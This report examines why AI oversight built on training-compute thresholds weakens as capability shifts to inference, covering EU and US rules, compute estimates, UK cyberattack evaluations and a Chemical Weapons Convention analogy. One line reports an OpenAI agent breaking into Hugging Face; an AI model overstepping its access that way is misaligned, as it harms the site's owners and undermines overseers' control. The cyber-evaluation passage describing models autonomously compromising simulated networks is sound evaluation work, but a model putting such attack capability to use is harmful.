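# Verifying limits on dangerous AI use when capability comes from inference rather than training

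## Why oversight has relied on training compute, and what inference changes

Verifying a limit on artificial intelligence (AI) means checking that a company or state follows a rule about its AI systems, rather than taking its word for it. Most rules on advanced AI apply when a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power, or compute, to train a model. Models now gain much of their ability from compute used later, to run the finished model, and this can happen in many ordinary commercial data centres at once.

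A biology project gives an idea of the scale. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, found an unknown enzyme system with only high-level direction from its scientists. However, a University of Copenhagen expert quoted in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) said the finding matched work that the expert's team had been sharing with Claude. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions of AI agents, which are copies of a model that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. If every session had lasted the full 21.5 hours, the total would be about 20,000 agent-hours, but the true figure must be lower because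 agents opened new tasks as they went. All the sessions ran on an existing model, Claude Mythos 5, so a regulator watching only for new training runs would not have detected the search.

### Training, inference and how to count them

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that combines them with input text. Training sets the parameters. The computer reads a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It does this over trillions of tokens, and later stages of training reward the model for good answers to whole problems. Inference uses the parameters without changing them. Given a request, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

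Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. One such operation is a FLOP, and AI chips perform huge numbers of them at once. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" on that basis. The size of a training run is the number of chips, times their rated speed, times the fraction of that speed they actually reach, times the duration. Ten thousand H100s working at 40 percent of their rated speed for 30 days perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

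### Why regulators chose training compute

For years, using more compute to train models made them more capable by fairly predictable amounts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes how lawmakers relied on this pattern to set training-compute thresholds, which let them put duties on a handful of the most capable systems and leave the rest of the industry alone. Researchers disagreed about how good a proxy for capability training compute was, but nobody had a workable alternative.

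Compute is also better suited to inspection than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but a supplier can withhold chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that large-scale development needs big clusters, which outsiders can detect and measure, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The brief describes a reporting scheme that relies on these facts. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check for that notice before granting access. Such a scheme is practical because large training runs are few. Each one ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months and costs a great deal, and an auditor could work out the total compute used from the operator's records.

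Even for training, the method has become somewhat less effective. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Several companies now have about that many or more, so a run of that size, which would once have stood out, takes up a few percent of their capacity.

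### Three ways to get more from a finished model

Inference scaling means getting better results from a model by letting it compute longer, try more times or run in many copies. The best-known method is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Each extra token requires another pass through the model's parameters. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, became more accurate on difficult mathematics problems as it spent more compute on each one. Ord notes that its successor, o3, could use 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

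A user can also put the same problem to a model many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1 percent, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of success. A person or program has to recognise the right answer, so the gains are largest in fields where answers are easy to check, such as programming and parts of mathematics. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. More than a fifth of the designs worked overall, but the success rate for individual targets ranged from 90 percent down to zero.

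Many copies can also divide up a large job, as they did in the enzyme search. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it. Constantin writes that the agents recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters from a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, scored 3,564 candidate partner families, and filed 19 reports for people to read. An operator running enough copies can explore many side paths, and the discovery came from one of them, when an agent reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern.

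Ord points out that current techniques often reach a plateau where more compute stops helping, although developers keep finding ways to raise it. Inference can also feed into training. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep its best answers, and train the next model on them. OpenAI may have made o3 this way, using the output of o1. An inspector who established that a set of chips was doing inference would still not know whether the results went to customers or into a new model.

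### Why inference spreads more easily

Training is hard to spread across distant sites because the chips must synchronise often. In the common arrangement, each group of chips processes a different portion of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then combine their results so that every copy of the model is identical before the next step begins. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange involves on the order of two terabytes. Training repeats this exchange many thousands of times, and one slow link delays every chip. Developers therefore put the chips on one campus or connect a few sites with very fast lines. Some methods synchronise less often, which makes training easier to distribute, but inference is still much easier to distribute.

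Inference has no such step. A single copy of a large model does need several chips with fast links between them, but two copies answering separate requests don't need to exchange anything. Agents on a shared project do exchange data, but it is mostly text, which needs little bandwidth. The enzyme search used 215.6 million tokens over 21.5 hours, or about 2,800 tokens a second. At a rule of thumb of four characters per token, that is 11 kilobytes a second, well within the capacity of a household internet connection. With a copy of the model and the database at each site, an operator could have split the search's sessions among fifty data centres in ten countries and lost little time.

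The job can be small as well as scattered. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic gave its models up to 12,500 H100-hours in one 48-hour session for the protein designs. That is about 260 chips running for two days, which even at their maximum rated speed would perform about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

Ord expects the shift from training to inference to weaken several oversight tools. Governments will find it harder to track frontier AI by watching the largest data centres. Identity checks on cloud customers and export controls on chips are also likely to be less effective, because more companies can supply the relevant compute.

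### How much compute goes to inference, and who holds it

The share of compute used for inference is uncertain because OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity year by year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after using most of it for research in 2024. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 still went to research and training. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts the inference share for the whole industry at two thirds, up from one third in 2023. This figure deserves less weight because it comes from an investment firm, but it may be consistent with the others, since companies outside the leading group probably use a larger share of their compute to run models. The growth of inference is easier to establish than its share. According to Epoch AI's *Data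 Insights*, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Estimates of who uses the chips start from disclosures of electrical power where they exist, and otherwise from financial filings, outside analysts' figures and studies of individual data centres. The estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are as follows.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
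|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

A separate estimate for OpenAI, based on its reported cloud spending, is 1.64 million, close to the figure based on power. The estimates for Google and Meta are less certain because outsiders do not know how either company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business.

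The five medians add up to about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working stock at the same date at about 16 million if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the working stock. The rest probably serves smaller developers, companies running open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), and systems that recommend content or generate images and video. A monitoring scheme that covered only the five developers would therefore miss a great deal of hardware.

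Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to an Epoch AI dataset that does not cover every chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Cloud companies also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own branded services, over which the developer may have no operational control. To learn what a chip was doing, an inspector may have to combine information from its owner, the model's developer and the customer. The 29 percent that the five companies do not own is still about 5 million H100-equivalents, based on Stanford's figure for the world total, or some 19,000 times what the protein session needed.

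Counting buildings gives a cruder measure. Epoch AI lists more than 500 large clusters used for training and deployment. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States alone, but that figure apparently includes many that do no AI work.

This could change quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which the two companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. They would hold about 80 percent within five years. Inspectors would then have fewer companies to check, but they would know no more about what customers wanted the models for.

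### Four things a rule could limit

A rule could limit building a model, as the training-compute thresholds do, and a checker would then need reliable compute totals for a few very large jobs. It could limit having chips, as export controls do, and the checker would count chips and trace their buyers. It could limit running a model, whether altogether, above some amount, or for certain customers, and the checker would have to find out what kind of job the chips are running. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is possible, now or in the near future, to verify how compute is divided between training and inference. Finally, a rule could ban running a model for a particular purpose, such as working out how to make a nerve agent, while still allowing the same model to be used for medicine.

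Existing thresholds do not attempt that last task. Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), describes them as addressing "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A threshold that took inference into account would depend on how someone used the model as well as on the model itself.

A ban on using AI for certain purposes is the hardest of these limits to verify. A search for a useful enzyme and a search for a toxin can involve the same arithmetic at the same rate and draw the same power. The searches differ in the wording of the request and in how someone later uses the answer. Power meters and network monitors fitted to existing hardware could show when chips are busy and how they communicate, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that these devices could not confirm what the chips were computing.

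If each task takes a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Large-scale misuse therefore still needs a lot of hardware, which inspectors can count. Ord sees an exception for actors who want high performance on just a few tasks, such as finding information needed to acquire chemical or biological weapons. It is an open question whether anyone can verify a limit on what inference is used for in such cases, and what access to other people's data centres they would need.

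The chemical industry has faced a version of this problem since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The convention bans toxic chemicals according to the purpose for which someone holds them. Many ordinary chemical plants could serve peaceful or hostile purposes with much the same equipment, so international inspectors have to try to tell which purpose a plant serves.

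## The EU's training-compute threshold and how far inference can replace training

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. It falls into the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capability and presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

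The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the threshold works in practice. A provider has to estimate its total training compute before the main training run begins, since it must book the chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. The provider can argue that its model is weaker than the compute suggests, but it carries the burden of proof, and the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason for exemption. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

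### What counts towards the total

Providers may estimate training compute from the number of chips and hours used or from the model's design. For most large language models, the second method uses the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission allows an error of 30 percent, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25.

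Inference compute counts toward the EU's training-compute threshold when a developer uses it to make training data that the developer keeps private. The total must include compute used for output that the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
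| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model that the new model learns from by distillation | No |
| Training separate models that score the new model's answers | No |
| Safety tests, and research that only teaches the staff something | No |
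| Answering users' requests after release | No |

Excluding parent models from the compute count could matter a great deal. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a parent model with 300 billion parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and then generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the data takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a new model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens that include this data takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's official total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, although it learned from a model trained with five times the threshold.

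The rules are looser still for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company could therefore take an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train it to reason for longer, without taking on a provider's duties.

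### Models below the line, and the Commission's powers

The Commission can also add a model trained with less compute than the threshold to the class if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of training compute. The later criteria include the model's results on capability tests, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. These allow the Commission to consider what a model can do with a large amount of inference compute. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

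A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, but a provider below it has no such duty, so the Commission must find the model itself and build a case for designating it. It has been able to do so only since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These powers apply to models and their providers, but not to a customer who runs a model for a harmful purpose or to the owner of the data centre where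 it runs.

### The higher line in American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used the same number. California counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the model for good answers. Its definition does not mention compute used to generate training data, which the EU explicitly includes.

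The American threshold of 10^26 operations now seems too high for its purpose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the further remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the company's largest models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. However, some of the models below the threshold did advance the state of the art.

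Anthropic has concluded that the threshold should be lowered from 10^26 FLOPs to 10^25. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises remarks by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. McCandlish said that the higher figure was a starting point when Anthropic supported SB 53, and that the company had recommended the lower one since June 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and McCandlish said that relying on the higher figure had left the incident outside regulation. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently.

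The investor David Sacks objects that the threshold of 10^25 operations in a federal bill that Anthropic drafted would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He is probably right that it would reach smaller companies over time, because a fixed number of operations costs less each year as chips get cheaper. But Kaplan's disclosure implies that a company can also be at the frontier while using less compute than lawmakers expected.

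### Ord's two arguments

Better algorithms account for much of this drift. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives two further reasons to expect training thresholds to fail, both involving inference.

The first is that inference scaling can give a model the performance of one from a higher training class. Ord suggests a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

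effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of effective training compute. It would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. By the same rule, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP takes about 27 times the usual inference. A user could reserve the extra inference for a few important tasks.

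In Ord's other argument, developers train a new model on answers that an older one reached by long reasoning. The new model learns to give those answers without the reasoning, so it starts from a higher level and the developers can repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. A neural network suggested promising moves, a search program used those suggestions to look many moves ahead, and the network then learned to predict what the search had found. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network played at roughly the level of a human professional without search, and far better than any human with it. Go has a clear winner, which makes it easy to tell good training data from bad. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models, where it might soon stop producing gains or require ever larger models.

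The two arguments have different consequences for the EU. Inference after release never counts toward the training-compute total, but compute used to generate training data privately does, so repeated rounds should eventually push a model over 10^25 FLOP if the developer keeps honest accounts. Here Ord is mainly concerned about timing, because a company could improve a model internally for a long time before it releases anything, and most of the Act's duties depend on release.

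### Testing the first argument

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked Ord's claims against public test results. The work was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a stake in the answer because it has proposed a treaty with its own training thresholds. The data cover four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning about long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens each model produced and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

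In every half-year of releases with enough data, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before they stopped improving. The rate of improvement per token showed no consistent trend. When Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training compute, those trained with more compute scored higher at any given token budget. If each level of training compute has a ceiling, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can't match one trained with 10^27 FLOP however long it runs, and a training threshold does put some limit on what inference can add.

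There are reasons to be cautious about the ceiling. The ten best results in one band mostly come from different models than the ten best in the next, so the curves don't follow a single model as its budget grows. Any curve also has to flatten as it nears the benchmark's maximum score. Models with more training compute tend to be newer, so they also benefit from better algorithms. The training figures for most closed models are outside estimates, and Kaplan's disclosure came four months later. If the estimates for the Claude models were too high, the analysis placed some strong models in the wrong group and probably made training compute look more necessary than it is.

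Ruiloba Portilla also did not study repeated attempts at the same problem, which leaves out one of the main forms of inference scaling.

The benefit varied greatly between tasks. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of handling customer-service conversations with software tools, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder benchmarks. This would make inference a poor substitute for training on the hardest tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla at one point draws the opposite conclusion from the same result. Each comparison used only two effort settings per model.

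### What the trade costs in tokens and in FLOP

In Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole GPQA Diamond test to score 70 percent, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The post describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. The published number may be a slip for "14 times". The correction makes inference a somewhat better substitute for training than the post suggests. The corrected figure is still within the range of an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

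Both numbers are approximate. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude in training compute, so the true gap could be anywhere from a factor of about 3 to about 30.

Tokens also aren't the right unit for someone who wants to know how much hardware the work needs. A smaller model does less arithmetic for each token, which offsets part of the cost of producing more of them. The conversion requires some assumptions:

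- Each token costs two operations per parameter.
- Both models have the number of parameters that makes the best use of their training compute, which means about 20 training tokens per parameter. Ten times the training compute then goes with about 3.2 times the parameters.
- The extra cost of keeping track of a long text is small enough to ignore.

On these assumptions the models have about 91 billion and 289 billion parameters.

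| | 10^24 FLOP model | 10^25 FLOP model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the test | 1,600,000 | 111,300 | 14.4 |
| Operations per token | 1.8 × 10^11 | 5.8 × 10^11 | 0.32 |
| FLOP for the test | 2.9 × 10^17 | 6.4 × 10^16 | 4.5 |

The smaller model needs 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as much compute. The second assumption has the most influence on this result. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the number activated can grow slowly with training compute. The larger gpt-oss model activates 5.1 billion parameters and the smaller 3.6 billion, a ratio of 1.4. With that ratio, the smaller model would need about 10 times as much compute. A range of 4.5 to 10 times seems reasonable for this benchmark.

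In absolute terms, the smaller model's extra inference is small, at about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP for the whole test, or roughly five minutes on one H100 chip at 40 percent of its rated speed. Training the smaller model saved its developer 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would have to repeat the test about 40 million times before the extra inference used up that saving. A company with hundreds of millions of users may well run that much inference, so it has good reason to train the larger model. For someone with a few thousand questions, the smaller model uses far less compute overall, provided that it can do the task at all.

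### Evidence on the second argument

Ruiloba Portilla found less direct evidence on whether developers are feeding inference back into training. Models have been getting smaller relative to the most efficient size for their training compute, with the ratio falling to about 0.58 times its previous value each year. Developers train them on more tokens to compensate. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which helps anyone who wants to generate a lot of training data. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks has also been falling, by a median factor of 73 a year. That estimate is very unstable, since a different way of averaging gives 32,000, which drops to 27 when one group of results is excluded.

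A company would also want cheap inference simply to serve many customers, so these trends can't show that the loop is operating, but they do suggest that it faces few obstacles. They also matter for the Commission's accounting rule, because a smaller model can generate the same amount of data with fewer operations. A parent with 100 billion active parameters would have to generate 50 trillion tokens before generating them alone took 10^25 FLOP. If its answers are good, a developer might need only a small fraction of those tokens.

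### Cyberattack tests with different token budgets

Science questions test for dangerous uses only indirectly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how larger token budgets affect models' performance in cyberattacks. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), its researchers built two simulated targets: a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully, and an industrial control system that takes seven. They tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, and counted how many steps each completed without human help.

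Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59 percent. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of completed steps, and the researchers saw no plateau within the range they tested. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement. On the company network, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, work that the institute estimated would take a human expert about six hours. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

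Newer models made a bigger difference than larger token budgets did. With 10 million tokens, the average on the company network rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. GPT-4o would have needed about 6,000 times as many tokens to match Opus 4.6, even if every tenfold increase had raised its average by 59 percent. This agrees with Ruiloba Portilla's finding that a weak model can't easily make up the difference by running longer. The newer models' developers had also improved the algorithms and the later stages of training, so these results don't show that training compute made the models better.

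In April 2026 the institute tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the same company network. The model completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The simulations have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, so success rates against a well-protected organisation would probably be lower.

A budget of 100 million tokens requires little compute compared with any training threshold. If a model used 300 billion parameters for every token, the budget would require 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or six millionths of the EU threshold. One H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed could perform that much computation in less than a day. A real system would need several chips to hold such a model and would use them less efficiently, but the total would still be trivial for a data centre.

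The results also complicate the safety tests that a threshold triggers. *The Inference Gap*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that a test with a fixed inference budget can go out of date even if the model never changes. A company might test with 10 million tokens, find that its model fails to complete an attack, and release it. A customer with ten times the budget could get further than the company's testers. Testing at several budgets and publishing the whole curve would help, since a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives some idea of how much the next tenfold increase will improve performance. The testers would still have to guess how many tokens an attacker might use.

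### What a training threshold catches

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP still catches a developer that trains a large new model from scratch, and does so before the training is finished. This is useful because the strongest models have so far come from such developers, and neither the benchmark data nor the cyberattack tests suggest that an old model with a huge inference budget can match them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The EU's rules come close to this, because the Commission can test models above the threshold and designate others below it.

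The threshold is much less reliable for a distilled model, whose official total leaves out most of the compute that produced its abilities. It also misses a model that someone has modified with less than a third of the original compute. In both cases the Commission can still act, but it first has to learn that the model exists and what it can do.

Lowering the threshold to allow for inference would quickly make it too broad. On Ord's rule of thumb, using 100 times the usual inference is equivalent to adding 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute. To catch every model that could reach the 10^26 level with that much inference, a regulator would have to set the threshold at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Allowing for 10,000 times the usual inference would lower it to about 1.6 × 10^23. The Commission treats language models as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold that low would cover almost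 every general-purpose language model. Ord suggests a lower threshold only for models that have had extra training to make use of long reasoning, but most leading models have now had such training.

No training-compute threshold, however low, covers how people use an existing model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and lets it use a hundred times the usual number of tokens adds nothing to its training compute, so they have nothing to report.

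## What the Chemical Weapons Convention makes industry declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemicals by purpose, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance, can't observe intentions. So member states report which sites handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals, and the OPCW checks those reports.

### A ban on purposes

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is any substance that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses (such as industry, farming and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that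 don't rely on toxicity, and law enforcement.

Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. It depends on intent, but it also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the stated purpose, which outsiders can check more easily. A laboratory may hold 50 grams of sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, to study treatments for burns, but the same 50 grams held for an attack is a chemical weapon. A laboratory with five tonnes would struggle to justify that quantity as medical research.

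*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that the criterion keeps the treaty current by covering chemicals that nobody has made yet. It also covers common substances such as chlorine. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, and a plant that makes only chlorine has nothing to declare, but using it as a weapon in Syria's civil war was still a violation.

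Routine verification covers much less than the ban does. Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW, compares it with nuclear inspection. Strict accounting works when the items are few, easy to detect and made from materials that governments can control. Chemicals rarely meet those conditions, so the OPCW relies on risk assessment and spot checks. The negotiators therefore had to decide which chemicals industry would have to declare, and above what quantities.

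### Three schedules and a wider category

The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents, such as sulfur mustard, and their closest precursors, which have few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must do most of its production at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres.

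Schedule 2 contains less dangerous agents and important precursors with some commercial uses. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

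The treaty also covers "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which make large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any of the lists. Almost every carbon compound counts, including acetone, a common solvent. The production threshold for declaration is lower for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because the best-known warfare agents contain these elements. The nerve agent sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard contains sulfur. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

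The thresholds below come from the treaty's Verification Annex, and all of them are amounts per year.

| Category | Example | A state must declare a site above | The OPCW can routinely inspect it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sulfur mustard | 100 g; any amount at the state's single small-scale facility or its one extra facility for protective work | No minimum: every declared facility |
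| Schedule 2, part A, chemicals marked with an asterisk | BZ, which causes delirium | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, other chemicals | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF: all unlisted organic chemicals at the site | Acetone | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF: one unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, made at one plant | Malathion, an insecticide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

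The annex sets no inspection threshold for Schedule 1 chemicals. The Office of Technology Assessment's summary gives one of 10 kilograms, but that figure is the most that a facility other than the single small-scale facility may produce in a year.

The categories also count different activities. For Schedule 2, a site's total includes what it produced, processed or consumed in any of the past three years, or plans to in the next. A factory that mixes two tonnes of thiodiglycol into ink must therefore be declared, even though it made none of the chemical. For Schedule 3, only production counts, so a cosmetics company that buys 1,000 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 precursor, has no site to declare.

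States give less detail about the chemicals that industry makes in larger volumes. For a Schedule 2 site, a state reports the name and exact amount of each chemical, the plant's capacity, and whether the product goes to other companies, to traders or abroad. For a Schedule 3 site, it reports the chemical's name and purpose, but only a range for the amount, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. For an OCPF, it reports who runs the site, where it is, its main activities, roughly how many plants it has, and a broad range for its output, but doesn't have to name the chemical.

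### One site at three levels of output

Suppose a company has one site with a single plant, which makes one organic chemical that isn't on any of the lists. The rules for OCPFs apply as follows.

| Output in a year | Must the state declare the site? | Can the OPCW routinely inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 150 tonnes, without phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | No | No |
| 250 tonnes of the same chemical | Yes, in the range "under 1,000 tonnes" | Yes |
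| 40 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus | Yes, in the range "under 200 tonnes" | No |

At 150 tonnes, the company is below the 200-tonne limit. That limit applies to the total of all unlisted organic chemicals made at a site, so if a second plant on the same site made 60 tonnes of another one, the total would be 210 tonnes and the state would have to declare the site. If the company made 150 tonnes at each of two separate sites, the state would not have to declare either.

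The phosphorus plant, at 40 tonnes, exceeds the special limit of 30 tonnes, so the state must declare it and report that the site has one such plant. The OPCW can't inspect it routinely because the threshold for routine inspection is more than 200 tonnes. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which handles UK declarations, accordingly tells companies that most, but not all, declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection.

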